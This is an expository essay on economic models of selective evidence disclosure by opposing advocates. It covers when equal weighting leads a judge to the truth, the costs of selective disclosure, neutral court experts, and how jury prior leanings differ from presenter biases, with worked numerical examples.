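The four estimates leave an impartial judge slightly wrong, because the two sides happen to hide items of different importance. Cao and Sun find that this error disappears in large stocks if certain conditions hold. Items must be right on average, the two stocks must follow the same distribution, no single item may carry much of the weight, and the weight on the starting value must shrink towards zero. The balance equation then becomes

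r × (average distance by which items exceed c) = (1 − r) × (average distance by which they fall short of it)

where items on the other side of c count as zero in each average. The value of c that solves this is the r-expectile of the distribution. An expectile is a generalisation of the mean, the point at which deviations above and below balance once one side counts for more. With r = 1/2, it is the mean itself, because the expected deviations above and below a mean are always equal. Equal shares therefore lead the judge to the full-evidence verdict, even though each side hides a substantial part of its stock and she makes no allowance for it. Any other share leads her to a different expectile and so to the wrong verdict.

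The distribution need not be symmetric for the verdict to match the average. In one of Cao and Sun's examples, a fifth of the studies on each side estimate an effect at 9 and the rest estimate it at 4, so the average is 5. The upward advocate shows only his 9s and the downward advocate only his 4s. With equal shares, the verdict is still 5, because the few large deviations above it add up to as much as the many small ones below it.

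The judge then sees four times as many studies from the downward advocate as from the upward one, which could easily look like bias. An editor who tried to correct this by giving each side's displayed studies the same total weight would have to count each 9 four times as heavily as each 4, and the verdict would rise to 6.5. Balance among the studies shown is therefore a poor guide, because the weights need to be equal across all the studies the advocates could have shown.

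In the basic model, each advocate sees the other's evidence. Cao and Sun also consider advocates who see only their own items and do not know the true state. As the stocks grow, every equilibrium still approaches the same verdict, provided that the two sides' payoffs change in proportion to the verdict and each side's items carry equal weight. Each advocate can estimate the state from his own evidence, work out roughly where the cutoff will be and show what lies on his side of it. To do this, he must know what distribution of evidence to expect in each state. The theorem also assumes stocks large enough to make that estimate accurate, so it is less informative about a trial with four exhibits.

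### The uniform example

The size of the error is easiest to calculate when evidence is uniform on the interval from 0 to 1, meaning that every value in that range is equally likely. The truth is then 0.5. Items exceed c by (1 − c)²/2 on average and fall short of it by c²/2, so the balance equation becomes r(1 − c)² = (1 − r)c², and the verdict is

c = √r / (√r + √(1 − r))

An equal share gives 0.50, a share of 0.6 gives 0.55, and a share of 0.9 gives 0.75.

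With full disclosure, all three would give the correct answer, 0.50. Each advocate's full stock of evidence averages 0.5, and a weighted average of two equal numbers is the same whatever the weights, even if the judge trusts one side nine times as much as the other.

| | Advocates show every item | Advocates choose what to show |
|---|---|---|
| Unbiased judge (r = 0.5) | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Biased judge (r = 0.9) | 0.50 | 0.75 |

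In this setting, selective disclosure and bias distort the verdict only in combination. The biased judge's verdict is undistorted under full disclosure only because the two stocks of evidence agree on average, and the unbiased judge's verdict is undistorted under selective disclosure only because the omissions are equally damaging on both sides. Neither condition held in the small damages case. There, selective disclosure alone moved the verdict from 52.5 to 55, bias alone moved it to about 56.7, and the two together moved it to 65.

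Most of the distortion in the bottom right cell would occur even if the advocates ignored the judge's bias. If they kept their cutoffs at 0.5, as they would for an impartial judge, the upward advocate's displayed items would average 0.75 and his opponent's 0.25. With a share of 0.9 for the upward advocate, the verdict would be 0.9 × 0.75 + 0.1 × 0.25 = 0.70.

But a verdict of 0.70 gives both advocates a reason to revise their selections. Items between 0.5 and 0.7 now pull the verdict down, so the upward advocate withdraws his and his opponent adds his own. The two groups of items match in number and value, but the judge gives the upward advocate's nine times the weight, so withdrawing them raises the verdict more than adding the opponent's lowers it. The verdict rises to almost 0.75 after this round and settles at 0.75.

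Cao and Sun prove that strategic adjustment always amplifies the bias in this way when both sides' evidence follows the same distribution. The effect depends on the size of the bias. Strategic adjustment accounts for a fifth of the error at r = 0.9, but at r = 0.6 the verdict would be 0.55 to two decimal places with or without it. A mildly biased judge errs mostly because she weights opposite selections unequally, and the advocates' reaction to her bias adds little to the error.

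In small cases the adjustment can work the other way. In the damages case, the judge would have awarded about 66.7 if the parties had kept showing 90 and 20 after she began to favour the claimant. The defendant added the 60, which brought the award down to 65, and the claimant had no middling item left to withdraw in response.

### Why the favoured advocate shows less

A judge who favours one side might be expected to encourage that side to present more. The uniform example shows the opposite.

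| Upward share r | Upward advocate shows | Average of his displayed items | Downward advocate shows | Average of his displayed items | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 50% of his stock | 0.75 | 50% of his stock | 0.25 | 0.50 |
| 0.6 | 45% | 0.78 | 55% | 0.28 | 0.55 |
| 0.9 | 25% | 0.88 | 75% | 0.38 | 0.75 |

The favoured advocate withdraws some items because, as the verdict rises, an item must be worth more to help him. An item worth 0.6 raises a verdict that would otherwise be 0.5 but lowers one that would otherwise be 0.75. His opponent, who wants a lower verdict, can now use evidence that would once have hurt his case, since even an item worth 0.7 lowers a verdict that would otherwise be 0.75.

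If each side held 100 items, the judge with a share of 0.9 would see 25 from the upward advocate and 75 from his opponent. The upward advocate's 25 items are his strongest, and they carry three quarters of the total weight of the evidence she sees. Someone who checked for bias by counting items would therefore wrongly conclude that she favoured the downward advocate. Cao and Sun call this a representation paradox. They prove it even where the two sides' evidence follows different distributions, so it is more general than the result that equal shares lead to the truth.

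Data could contradict the model's predictions. If an outside change increases one side's exposure, the verdict should move towards that side. That side should show a smaller fraction of its evidence, and the average of what it shows should be more extreme. Its opponent should show a larger fraction. To test this, a researcher would need access to everything the advocates could have shown, which the public record does not contain. Cao and Sun add that finding all four changes would not prove that strategy caused them, since an editor who changed his own selection rule at the same time could produce the same pattern. They do not report a test of these predictions.

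As the neglected side's share approaches zero, the verdict approaches the top of the scale. The favoured advocate shows only increasingly extreme items, and his opponent's evidence carries too little weight to stop the verdict from rising toward them. With full disclosure, the verdict would stay at 0.5 whatever the share.

Under these conditions, even a small weight on the neglected side lowers the verdict considerably. If the judge gives that side a 1 per cent share, the verdict falls from 1 to about 0.91. Near the extreme, the verdict's distance from the top of the scale is roughly the square root of the neglected side's share, so the first few percentage points lower the verdict the most. The exact rate depends on there being a reasonable amount of evidence near the ends of the scale, as in the uniform example.

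### A weight on items or a weight on sides

In the analysis so far, an advocate who withholds an item also loses its weight, so he must consider whether a weaker item is still worth presenting. Some judges may instead form one overall impression of each side's case and then combine the two, giving each side a fixed weight regardless of how much evidence it presented.

Cao and Sun analyse the institutional version, in which an advocate's unused exposure goes to the items he shows. Each advocate then shows only his most extreme item, because anything else would dilute it. When the advocates have large stocks of items, these two items lie at opposite ends of the scale, so the verdict becomes a mixture of the two ends and the truth no longer affects it.

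In one example, evidence runs from 0 to 1 and the truth is either 1/3 or 2/3. High values are more common in one state and low values in the other, but both kinds occur in each. If the judge weights every item equally, selective disclosure leads to the correct verdict in both states, but if the judge gives each side a fixed half share of the weight, the verdict is 1/2 in both and the judge learns nothing about which state is true.

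Reallocating only part of the unused exposure causes smaller errors. If a tenth of it passed to the items on display, the two verdicts would be about 0.662 and 0.338, still very close to the truth. But the verdict errs in a different direction in each state, so no single adjustment to the two sides' shares corrects both.

The benefit of equal shares in Cao and Sun's main result depends on advocates being unable to shift attention from weak evidence they hide to strong evidence they show. The case for equal treatment is therefore weaker for a rule that gives each side the same amount of time or space to fill as it likes, because such a rule is closer to a fixed share for each side than to an equal weight for each item.

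### The precision cost

Even where equal shares lead to the truth in large stocks of evidence, the verdict is less precise than it would be with full disclosure. In the uniform example, it is right on average but varies more from one stock to another.

Cao and Sun calculate this loss of precision for two equally large stocks of evidence drawn from the same distribution. The variance of the verdict is close to a constant divided by the total number of items. In the uniform example, the constant is 1/12 with full disclosure and 5/48 with selective disclosure, which is 25 per cent higher. The judge would therefore need 125 items under selective disclosure to be as precise as with 100 items under full disclosure. With 100 items in total, selective disclosure raises the standard deviation of her verdict from about 0.029 to about 0.032.

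Losing half the items at random would have doubled the constant to 1/6. Opposed advocates also hide half the items, but they do less harm because each shows the half that the other would leave out. With equal shares in a large stock, the upward advocate shows items from 0.5 to 1 and the downward advocate shows items from 0 to 0.5, so these items cover the whole range in the right proportions. Some information is still lost, because an upward advocate's hidden items could all have been slightly lower or much lower without changing what the judge sees.

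The extra variance equals the variance of an item's distance from the truth. It arises because one side's stock can by chance be more scattered than the other's. An advocate with a widely scattered stock has more extreme items to show and can hide the equally extreme items that point the other way. In large stocks, this adds an error of about half the difference between the two stocks' average distances from the truth. Under full disclosure, the judge would see the items on both sides of the truth, and their errors would tend to cancel.

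Small stocks also introduce a slight bias when the distribution is lopsided. In the example with values of 9 and 4, the best upward share for 80 items is about 0.487 instead of 0.5. Using it would reduce the expected squared error by only about 2.5 per cent, so an equal share is still a good rule. These results assume that the two sides' evidence is equally reliable and that the judge ignores gaps in the record. Neither assumption holds in every dispute.

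### What sharing the evidence does not cure

Cao and Sun's balance equation also works for a shared stock of evidence if the same list of items appears on both sides, although their paper does not include this extension. Each advocate shows the items on his side of the cutoff, so together they show everything.

For an impartial judge, this removes the loss of precision, because the two advocates can no longer hold stocks of evidence with different amounts of scatter. Her verdict is exactly the average of all the evidence.

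If the judge favours a presenter, however, sharing the evidence does not remove the bias. In the uniform example, a judge who gives the upward advocate's presentations nine times the weight still reaches 0.75. The upward advocate presents every item above that value and the opponent presents every item below it, so the judge sees the complete record but overweights the upward advocate's items.

The result is different if the judge favours evidence because of where it came from. Suppose half the stock came from each side's files, and she gives items from the upward advocate's files nine times the weight, whoever presents them. His opponent can then present the documents from those files that hurt his case. These also get nine times the weight, so the verdict returns to 0.50. Discovery can therefore do a great deal to correct a judge who trusts one side's documents too much, but much less to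 correct one who trusts its lawyer too much.

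## When unequal weights are the accurate ones

The judge reached the truth with equal weights in the uniform example because both sides' evidence followed the same distribution. In many disputes, the distributions differ. A claimant's surveyors may produce widely varying estimates while the defendant's stay close together, even though both groups are right on average. The claimant can then choose from estimates that are further from the truth, so a judge who weights the two sides equally will award too much.

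### Balancing the favourable deviations

Cao and Sun derive the share that corrects for this. As before, each advocate has a large separate stock of evidence, each stock averages out at the true value θ, and an item's weight disappears if its owner withholds it. The correction depends on two quantities:

Γ₁ = E[(X₁ − θ)⁺]  and  Γ₂ = E[(θ − X₂)⁺]

X₁ is an item drawn at random from the upward advocate's stock, X₂ is one drawn from the downward advocate's, and E is the average over all such draws. Γ₁ is therefore the average amount by which the upward advocate's items exceed the truth, counting items below the truth as zero. Γ₂ is the average amount by which the downward advocate's items fall short of the truth.

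Since both advocates use the verdict itself as their cutoff, it can settle at the truth only if the two sides pull equally hard there. That requires rΓ₁ = (1 − r)Γ₂, so the accurate upward share is

r* = Γ₂ / (Γ₁ + Γ₂)

Suppose the truth is 4, the upward advocate's estimates are spread evenly from 1.75 to 6.25, and his opponent's from 3 to 5. Half of the upward advocate's estimates are above 4, by 1.125 on average, so Γ₁ is 0.5625. Half of his opponent's are below 4, by 0.5 on average, so Γ₂ is 0.25. The accurate share for the upward advocate is 0.25/0.8125, or about 0.31. Equal shares would raise the verdict to 4.3 because his estimates are more widely spread, and the smaller share offsets that.

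When a side's stock of items is right on average, the total excess above the truth equals the total shortfall below it. Each Γ is then half the average distance of that side's items from the truth. The formula therefore compares how scattered the two stocks are, and lopsidedness alone doesn't affect the result.

A judge who saw all the estimates would be right on average whatever share of the weight she gave the scattered ones. Giving them less weight than the others would still make her verdict steadier, and with equally many estimates on each side, the steadiest share in this example would be about 0.16. With selected evidence, a share that low would push the verdict below 4, so the best weights differ from those for a complete record.

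Unequal weights therefore do not prove that a judge is biased or that her verdict is wrong. Even a judge who distrusted the upward advocate for no good reason might happen to give his estimates about the right weight.

When the advocates' stocks are unequal, selective disclosure can also make the verdict more precise than full disclosure would. In another of Cao and Sun's examples, nine in ten of the upward advocate's items lie slightly above the truth and the rest lie far below it. He hides the low items, which cause most of the noise. At the accurate share, about 0.19, the variance of the verdict is a third of what full disclosure would produce at the same share. Even if the judge saw everything and chose the weights that minimise variance, the variance would be about one and a half times as large as under selective disclosure.

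### One share for two possible truths

The formula gives the right share when the truth is known, but a judge who knew the truth would not need the advocates. Cao and Sun therefore also ask what share to set in advance.

In their example, a policy's true effect is 6 with probability 0.8 and 4 otherwise. If it is 4, the two sides' estimates have the ranges given above. If it is 6, the pattern reverses, with the upward advocate's estimates running from 5 to 7 and his opponent's from 3.75 to 8.25. The accurate share is then about 0.69 instead of 0.31.

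The table compares four shares by expected loss, the squared error of the verdict averaged over the two possibilities. Cao and Sun report the figures for 0.5 and 0.6098, and the other two rows follow from their formulas.

| Upward share | Verdict if the truth is 4 | Verdict if the truth is 6 | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.308 (accurate for 4) | 4.000 | 5.375 | 0.3125 |
| 0.5 (equal) | 4.300 | 5.700 | 0.0900 |
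| 0.6098 (best fixed share) | 4.477 | 5.870 | 0.0592 |
| 0.692 (accurate for 6) | 4.625 | 6.000 | 0.0781 |

No fixed share is right in both cases. A larger upward share raises the verdict whichever value is true, so only one share gives the correct verdict when the true value is 4, and a different one does when it is 6. The best compromise reduces the expected loss by about a third compared with equal shares. The error rises from 0.30 to 0.48 in the unlikely case and falls from 0.30 to 0.13 in the likely case.

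The share of 0.61 is above one half because of how the estimates scatter, and is not a nudge towards the more probable answer. If the upward advocate's estimates were the scattered ones when the truth was 6, and his opponent's were when it was 4, the best fixed share would be about 0.39, although 6 would still be four times as likely as 4. If both sides' estimates followed the same distribution in each case, equal shares would be right whatever the probabilities.

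### What the judge would need to know

A judge can choose the right share without knowing the answer if she knows how scattered one side's evidence is relative to the other's. For example, if the upward advocate's estimates were always 2.25 times as scattered as his opponent's, a share of 0.308 would be accurate whether the truth was 4 or 6, so she could set it before hearing any evidence.

Cao and Sun prove that advance information removes the error in large stocks if and only if it determines the accurate share. If it leaves doubt about the share, the smallest achievable loss lies between two fixed multiples of the remaining variance. In the two-value example, the share differs between the two values, so learning the share reveals the truth. In other disputes, a judge might know the accurate share while still being very unsure about the truth.

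The judge can't accurately measure the scatter from the exhibits alone. With equal shares and a truth of 4, the upward advocate shows estimates from 4.3 to 6.25 and his opponent shows estimates from 3 to 4.3. The first range is only 1.5 times as wide as the second, although the full stocks differ by a factor of 2.25. If the judge set her weights by these ranges, the advocates would also have a reason to choose exhibits that influence the weights, which Cao and Sun's model does not cover. The surveyors' records in earlier cases would probably be a better guide.

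### When weight moves to the items on display

All of these calculations assume that withholding an item also removes its weight. The earlier example, in which a fifth of the studies on each side estimate an effect at 9 and the rest at 4, shows how much the results depend on this assumption.

Equal shares gave the correct verdict of 5 because the upward advocate, who shows only 9s, uses a fifth of his share, while his opponent, who shows only 4s, uses four fifths of hers. If each advocate's unused weight instead moves to the studies they show, the 9s and the 4s each get half the total weight. The verdict rises to 6.5 because the 9s now count as much as the 4s, even though they are rare.

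If two studies in five were 9s, the true mean would be 6, and if four in five were, it would be 8. Weights bound to the studies would give the true mean in both cases, while transferable weights would give 6.5 each time.

Since the verdict under full transfer depends only on the extremes of the possible evidence, the upward share that a judge would need to correct it is

(θ − lowest value) / (highest value − lowest value)

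The correct share is 0.2, 0.4 or 0.8 when the true mean is 5, 6 or 8 respectively, so the judge would already have to know the true mean to choose the correct share.

Cao and Sun measure the harm for evidence that has the same distribution on both sides and the same possible range whatever the truth. Under full transfer, the lowest achievable expected loss is at least the variance of the truth, so the judge would do no worse if she ignored the hearing and announced the value she expected beforehand. With weights bound to items and equal shares, the loss is zero when stocks are large.

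The judge's expected loss is smaller if the extremes move with the truth. In the example where the effect is 4 or 6, going from 4 to 6 raises the upward advocate's highest estimate from 6.25 to 7 and his opponent's lowest from 3 to 3.75. Under full transfer, the verdict would therefore rise by 0.75 when the truth rose by 2. The expected loss at the best share would be 0.25, about four times the loss with weights bound to items, but well below the 0.64 from ignoring the evidence.

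Partial transfer leads each advocate to withhold some items that would help him slightly. An item just above the verdict pulls it up a little but also takes some of the transferred weight away from stronger items. This leaves a gap between the two cutoffs, and neither side shows the evidence closest to the verdict.

In the earlier example, where the truth is either 1/3 or 2/3, transferring a tenth of the unused weight barely moved the verdicts. If the higher value has a probability of 0.8 and the judge uses the best fixed share, Cao and Sun put the expected loss at about 0.00002. Under full transfer, the loss is about 0.018, more than 800 times as large. Judges therefore do not need to prevent every transfer of emphasis from weak exhibits to strong ones, though Cao and Sun do not claim that the loss rises steadily between these two points.

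### The case for a neutral source

A court that cannot find the right weights could look for evidence that neither side has selected, as in an inquisitorial system, where the court gathers evidence itself. *Evidence Production in Adversarial vs. Inquisitorial Regimes* (Kobayashi and Froeb, 2000) compares an idealised version of that system, which estimates the truth by averaging a neutral sample, with an adversarial system whose estimate depends on the most favourable item each party produces. The parties have better information but the inquirer is neutral, and neither system is always better.

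The adversarial estimate resembles a verdict under full transfer, and it can be more accurate than a neutral average. Suppose the possible estimates are spread evenly up to half a point on either side of the truth. The average of 100 neutral estimates would have a standard deviation of about 0.029. If two opposed parties each held 50 estimates, the midpoint between one side's highest and the other's lowest would have a standard deviation of about 0.014. The midpoint is accurate here because the ends of the range move exactly with the truth. In the example with nines and fours, the ends never move, so the midpoint stays at 6.5 while a neutral average approaches the true mean.

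The court may also be less willing than the parties to pay for neutral evidence. *Centralized vs. Decentralized Institutions for Expert Testimony* (Kim, 2015) compares experts hired by litigants with experts hired by the court. The judge in its model is sceptical and knows that litigants hide unfavourable reports.

Suppose, in Kim's model, that the defendant is in the right with probability 0.6. An expert finds evidence 90 per cent of the time, and that evidence favours the correct party 80 per cent of the time. Without an expert, the judge finds for the defendant and is right in 60 per cent of cases. A report in the plaintiff's favour would reverse her verdict, correctly in 28.8 per cent of cases and wrongly in 10.8 per cent. An expert therefore improves the court's accuracy by the difference, 18 percentage points, but raises the plaintiff's chance of winning by the sum, 39.6 points.

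If an expert's fee were 30 per cent of what a correct verdict is worth to the court, and 30 per cent of what winning is worth to either litigant, the plaintiff would hire an expert and the court would not. Leaving the hiring to the litigants would then produce the right verdict in 78 per cent of cases instead of 60 per cent.

The comparison reverses when the price is low enough. The judge would be right in about 80.6 per cent of cases if each litigant hired one expert, and in about 82.4 per cent if the court hired both. The difference comes from cases where the plaintiff's expert finds nothing and the defendant's expert finds evidence for the plaintiff. The defendant hides that report, and the judge cannot tell whether he is hiding evidence or his expert found nothing.

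In this example, the gain from neutrality is small compared with the loss from having no expert at all. Other numbers would change the size of each, but Kim finds the same trade-off in general. American federal courts can appoint experts under Rule 706 of the Federal Rules of Evidence but seldom do. Kim mentions judges' reluctance to interfere with the adversarial process as one reason.

The parties may also respond to a neutral expert by providing worse evidence. In *Court-Appointed Experts and Accuracy in Adversarial Litigation*, Kim and Koh (2018) find that such experts reduce errors overall but weaken the litigants' incentive to supply their own expert information. In *Adversarial Bias and Court-Appointed Experts in Litigation*, Kim and Yoon (2019) find that the judge again makes fewer mistakes, but litigants hire biased experts more often. If accuracy is the only concern, appointing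 an expert is therefore worthwhile in both models, but the benefit is smaller than it would be if the parties' evidence stayed the same.

In *Strategic behavior at trial* (Botelho, 2001), the court chooses how much weight to give each source. The parties dispute what proportion of a manufacturer's products are defective. The court can have its own expert test one or two products, or rely on the plaintiff's report, the defendant's, both, or its existing opinion.

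In Botelho's examples, the court never appoints an expert when the litigants know the true proportion. It relies on whichever party supports what it already believed. A court that expected 20 per cent of products to be defective relies on the defendant, who reports no defects in a sample of two, and it settles on 17 per cent. It reaches the same figure whether the true proportion is 20, 50 or 80 per cent.

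Part of this result follows from the model's assumptions. Botelho's court can check how many products a party tested but not how many were defective, so the defendant can report no defects even if most products are faulty. His report is closer to cheap talk than to verifiable evidence, and the court would learn nothing about the truth from it, whatever weight it gave the report.

When the litigants are themselves unsure of the proportion, the court appoints an expert in 7 of the 27 combinations of starting beliefs that Botelho examines. In other combinations, a litigant reports findings that hurt his own case because the court might otherwise disregard him and rely on his opponent. A court can therefore get more candour from a party if it is free to give that party no weight. But these are numerical examples with samples of at most two products, and Botelho presents them as possibilities,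 not general results.

A court can also rely on neutral evidence to a greater or lesser degree. *Rent-Seeking through Litigation* (Parisi 2000) models the choice between adversarial and inquisitorial procedure as a continuous scale, with litigants choosing how much effort to spend on winning. How far a court should move toward inquisitorial procedure depends partly on how neutral its own source is. *Optimal Resort to Court-Appointed Experts* (Lambert and Oytana 2019) assumes that a court's expert cares about reputation as well as truth. Jurors may also give evidence more or less weight because the court's expert presented it. Critics have worried that they would give it too much, but Botelho cites studies in which jurors seemed to pay court experts less attention than the parties' own.

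Cao and Sun's formula suggests that a neutral expert could help the judge without answering the disputed question. The expert could measure how scattered the estimates from each side's methods tend to be, for instance by asking both groups of surveyors to value buildings whose sale prices are already known. The judge could then set her weights before either party chose its exhibits. She would still rely on the parties for evidence, and the weights would be accurate only if neither side could move weight from the estimates it withheld to the ones it showed.

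## Why a prior leaning can wash out and a presenter bias does not

In most of the models so far, the advocates already hold their evidence. In many lawsuits they have to pay for it first, for instance by hiring laboratories or commissioning surveys. A party the jury disfavours can then respond by gathering more.

Froeb and Kobayashi (1996), in *Naive, Biased, Yet Bayesian*, found that this response can completely cancel a jury's prior leaning. In their model, two litigants pay to produce statistical evidence and show only part of it to a jury that is selection-naive and already has an opinion about the case. The jury still reaches the full-information decision as long as both litigants choose to produce evidence. Froeb and Kobayashi conclude that critics who object to juries' bias or use of simple rules may be overstating the problem.

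### How a head start disappears

Botelho compares the model to a coin-flipping experiment. Each litigant knows how often the coin lands heads and can buy flips at a constant price. Heads help the plaintiff and tails help the defendant. The jury's leaning is a beta distribution, which acts as if the jury had already seen some number of heads and tails. The verdict is the share of heads among the real and imagined flips combined.

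Suppose a buyer sues the supplier of a large shipment of valves, 60 per cent of which are faulty. The jury awards 1 million dollars times the share of valves it believes are faulty, so the correct award is 600,000 dollars. Either side can test randomly chosen valves for 10,000 dollars each. The buyer shows the jury only faulty valves, and the supplier shows only sound ones. On average, finding a faulty valve costs the buyer about 16,700 dollars, and finding a sound one costs the supplier 25,000 dollars.

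Let p be the true share of faulty valves and c the price of a test as a fraction of the million dollars, so that p is 0.6 and c is 0.01. A favourable item then costs the buyer c/p and the supplier c/(1 − p). If the jury has H faulty and T sound valves in mind, real and imagined, its estimate is H/(H + T). One more faulty valve raises the estimate by about T/(H + T)², and one more sound valve lowers it by about H/(H + T)². Each side keeps testing until the next item would gain it only as much as it costs:

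T/(H + T)² = c/p  and  H/(H + T)² = c/(1 − p)

Dividing the second equation by the first gives H/T = p/(1 − p), so the estimate H/(H + T) equals p. The total, H + T, is p(1 − p)/c, or 24 valves. The jury's starting counts affect only how many valves each side must add to reach H and T.

This calculation reconstructs the result from the model's assumptions and treats evidence as divisible. Froeb and Kobayashi illustrated their result with a numerical example covering several true values and jury leanings.

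If the jury starts with no opinion, each side tests 24 valves. On average, the buyer shows 14.4 faulty ones and hides 9.6 sound ones, while the supplier shows 9.6 sound ones and hides 14.4 faulty ones. Together they show the jury what one fully reported sample of 24 would contain, so the jury's naivety does no harm.

Now suppose the jury starts with 8 imagined faulty valves and 2 sound ones, an initial estimate of 80 per cent. One more faulty valve would raise the estimate to 81.8 per cent, worth about 18,000 dollars to the buyer, barely more than it costs. One more sound valve would lower it to 72.7 per cent, saving the supplier about 73,000 dollars, almost three times what it costs. The supplier therefore adds 7.6 sound valves and the buyer only 6.4 faulty ones, which again brings the totals to 14.4 faulty and 9.6 sound.

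The leaning still affects how much the parties spend on tests. The buyer spends about 107,000 dollars instead of 240,000, and the supplier spends 190,000 instead of 240,000. The buyer saves more because the jury already believed more of his case.

### When the leaning is too strong

If the jury starts with 20 faulty valves in mind and 2 sound ones, the buyer produces nothing, because 20 is already more than the 14.4 faulty valves he would want it to have in mind. The supplier adds about 6.3 sound valves and then stops, because another would cost more than it saved. The estimate falls from 0.91 to 0.71 and stays there, so the award is about $107,000 too high.

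If a test cost only 5,000 dollars, the two sides would want the jury to have 48 valves in mind, 28.8 of them faulty. The buyer would then have a reason to produce some evidence, and the estimate would return to 0.6. At 20,000 dollars a test, even the jury that started at 8 against 2 would end at 0.63.

An apparently neutral starting opinion can also keep the jury's estimate from reaching the true share. Suppose 95 per cent of the valves are faulty and the jury starts as if it had already seen one faulty valve and one sound one. Finding a sound valve would cost the supplier 200,000 dollars, so he doesn't look. The buyer stops testing when the jury's estimate of the faulty share reaches about 0.90, because the remaining gain wouldn't cover the cost of more tests. Botelho notes that the published numerical examples required each litigant to produce some evidence, which rules out cases like this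 one.

A jury that relies heavily on its own opinion may also discourage the parties from investigating at all. Daughety and Reinganum (1998), in *On the Economics of Trials*, attribute this point to the judge and scholar Richard Posner. They add that a careful defendant probably finds it easier to produce favourable evidence, so a jury that gives such evidence little weight also weakens the incentive to take care.

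They see some legal rules as ways to keep attention on the evidence. In an example they quote from Posner, a bus injures someone on a route where one company runs 80 per cent of the buses. The victim can't win on that statistic alone, although a juror reasoning only from probabilities might think it enough.

### What a multiplier does

Farmer and Pecorino (2000), in *Does jury bias matter?*, tried another form of bias and found that it generally does affect the outcome. According to Botelho, they made the bias multiplicative instead of additive and also let the scale of the arguments affect how the jury perceives them.

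The effect of a multiplier alone is easy to work out in the valve case. What follows extends the calculation above and is not Farmer and Pecorino's own formula. Suppose the jury multiplies the buyer's items by a presenter weight α and the supplier's by β. Its estimate is then αH/(αH + βT), and the parties stop when

αβT/(αH + βT)² = c/p  and  αβH/(αH + βT)² = c/(1 − p)

Dividing these equations gives the same ratio of faulty to sound valves as before, p to 1 − p. The parties produce evidence in the right proportions, but the jury then weighs it wrongly:

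estimate = αp / (αp + β(1 − p))

If the buyer's items count double, the estimate is 0.75 and the award is 150,000 dollars too high. The formula does not include the price of a test, so cheaper evidence would not reduce this error.

| Jury | Buyer shows | Supplier shows | Final estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| No bias | 14.4 | 9.6 | 0.60 |
| Starts at 8 against 2 | 6.4 | 7.6 | 0.60 |
| Starts at 20 against 2 | 0 | 6.3 | 0.71 |
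| Counts the buyer's items double | 11.25 | 7.5 | 0.75 |
| Starts at 8 against 2 and counts the buyer's items double | 7.25 | 5.5 | 0.75 |

In the last row, the head start washes out and the multiplier remains. (The multiplier does not apply to the imagined valves, since neither party presented them.)

The two biases affect the parties' incentives differently. Suppose the buyer has shown 12 faulty valves and the supplier 8 sound ones. An unbiased jury's estimate of the share that are faulty would rise by 1.9 percentage points with another faulty valve and fall by 2.9 points with another sound one. If the jury had started with a leaning equivalent to having seen 8 faulty valves and 2 sound ones, those changes would be 1.1 and 2.2 points. The supplier's next valve would then have twice the effect of the buyer's instead of one and a half times, which gives him a reason to search harder than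 the buyer.

With a multiplier of 2, the figures are 1.5 and 2.3 points. Their ratio is almost the same as for the unbiased jury, so the supplier has no reason to increase his effort relative to the buyer's. He could still bring the estimate back to 0.6 by showing 15 sound valves instead of 7.5, but the extra valves would cost him 187,500 dollars and reduce the award by only 150,000.

A presenter bias that doubles the weight of the buyer's items has the same effect on the verdict as halving the price he pays for tests. It applies to every item he goes on to produce, whereas a prior leaning is a fixed advantage that the other side can match.

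Weighting items by their origin need not distort the estimate in this way. If the jury gave double weight to certificates from one laboratory, both parties could hire that laboratory. Each side's items would then count double, and the estimate would be 0.6 again.

The distinction between a prior leaning and a presenter bias limits how far Froeb and Kobayashi's result can reassure critics of juries. Grofman and Wales examine the over- or underweighting of evidence for guilt. When each side shows only what helps it, this bias scales up or down the weight of everything the prosecution presents.

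### A fair court and unequal parties

If halving one side's costs has the same effect as doubling its weight, an impartial court can go wrong in the same way. Daughety and Reinganum study this with a different model. Each litigant consults experts one at a time, pays for each opinion and presents only the most favourable one. The court has no prior leaning and treats the two submissions symmetrically, awarding their average when damages are at issue.

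Suppose the true loss is 100,000 dollars and experts' estimates are spread evenly between 50,000 and 150,000. Each estimate costs the plaintiff 4,000 dollars and the defendant 1,000. By Daughety and Reinganum's formulas, the plaintiff stops at the first estimate above 110,000 and the defendant at the first below 70,000. Their submissions average 130,000 and 60,000, so the average award is 95,000. If both paid the same price per estimate, the average award would be 100,000.

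Even when both sides pay the same for each estimate, the average award can differ from the true loss if the estimates are lopsided. Daughety and Reinganum also consider an exponential distribution, in which most estimates fall below the true loss and a few lie far above it. For a loss of 100,000 dollars, their formula gives an average award of about 176,000 if each estimate costs 5,000 dollars, because the plaintiff can afford to keep looking for a very high one. At 40,000 dollars an estimate, he accepts a lower one and the average award is about 91,000. They expect the cost of experts to rise with the size of the loss, but less than proportionally. In that case, people with small losses tend to receive too little and people with large ones may receive too much.

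The stakes can also differ. In a trial that decides liability first and damages second, a defendant who loses the first stage pays the award plus his costs in the second, while a plaintiff who wins the first stage gains the award minus his costs in the second. The defendant therefore has more at stake and searches harder for evidence on liability. The effect on the court's assessment may be small. In the example with evenly spread damages estimates, the court's average assessment of the probability of liability would be about 0.49 if the true probability is 0.5, evidence on it is spread evenly from 0 to 1, and estimates in both stages cost 4,000 dollars.

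Other errors of adversarial procedure do fade as evidence accumulates. In *Adversarial Decision Making*, Froeb, Ganglmair and Tschantz (2016) consider parties who offer competing interpretations of the evidence. A more extreme interpretation is less likely to win but gains its party more if it does. The paper finds that decisions favour the party with the less likely and more extreme interpretation, but this bias disappears as the evidence grows.

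### When a prior leaning is itself a multiplier

The jury in the valve case could outgrow its opinion because the opinion was equivalent to a fixed number of valves. On a question with only two answers, a prior leaning may work differently. Skaperdas and Vaidya (2009), in *Persuasion as a Contest*, model a court that must decide whether a defendant is guilty and takes the evidence at face value. They represent the combined force of the evidence by the strength of one side's case divided by the strength of the other's, raised to a power. In odds, their rule is

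odds after the hearing = odds before × bias towards one side's evidence × (strength of A's case / strength of B's case)^μ

where μ measures how sensitive the court is to differences in strength. The prior leaning and the bias towards a side's evidence both multiply the odds, so from the verdict alone nobody could tell them apart.

Suppose μ is 1 and the truth favours A, so equal spending makes A's case one and a half times as strong as B's. A judge with no leaning would give A a 60 per cent chance of being right. A judge who started at odds of four to one for A would give A an 86 per cent chance. If both sides doubled the strength of their cases, the ratio would not change and her estimate would stay at 86 per cent.

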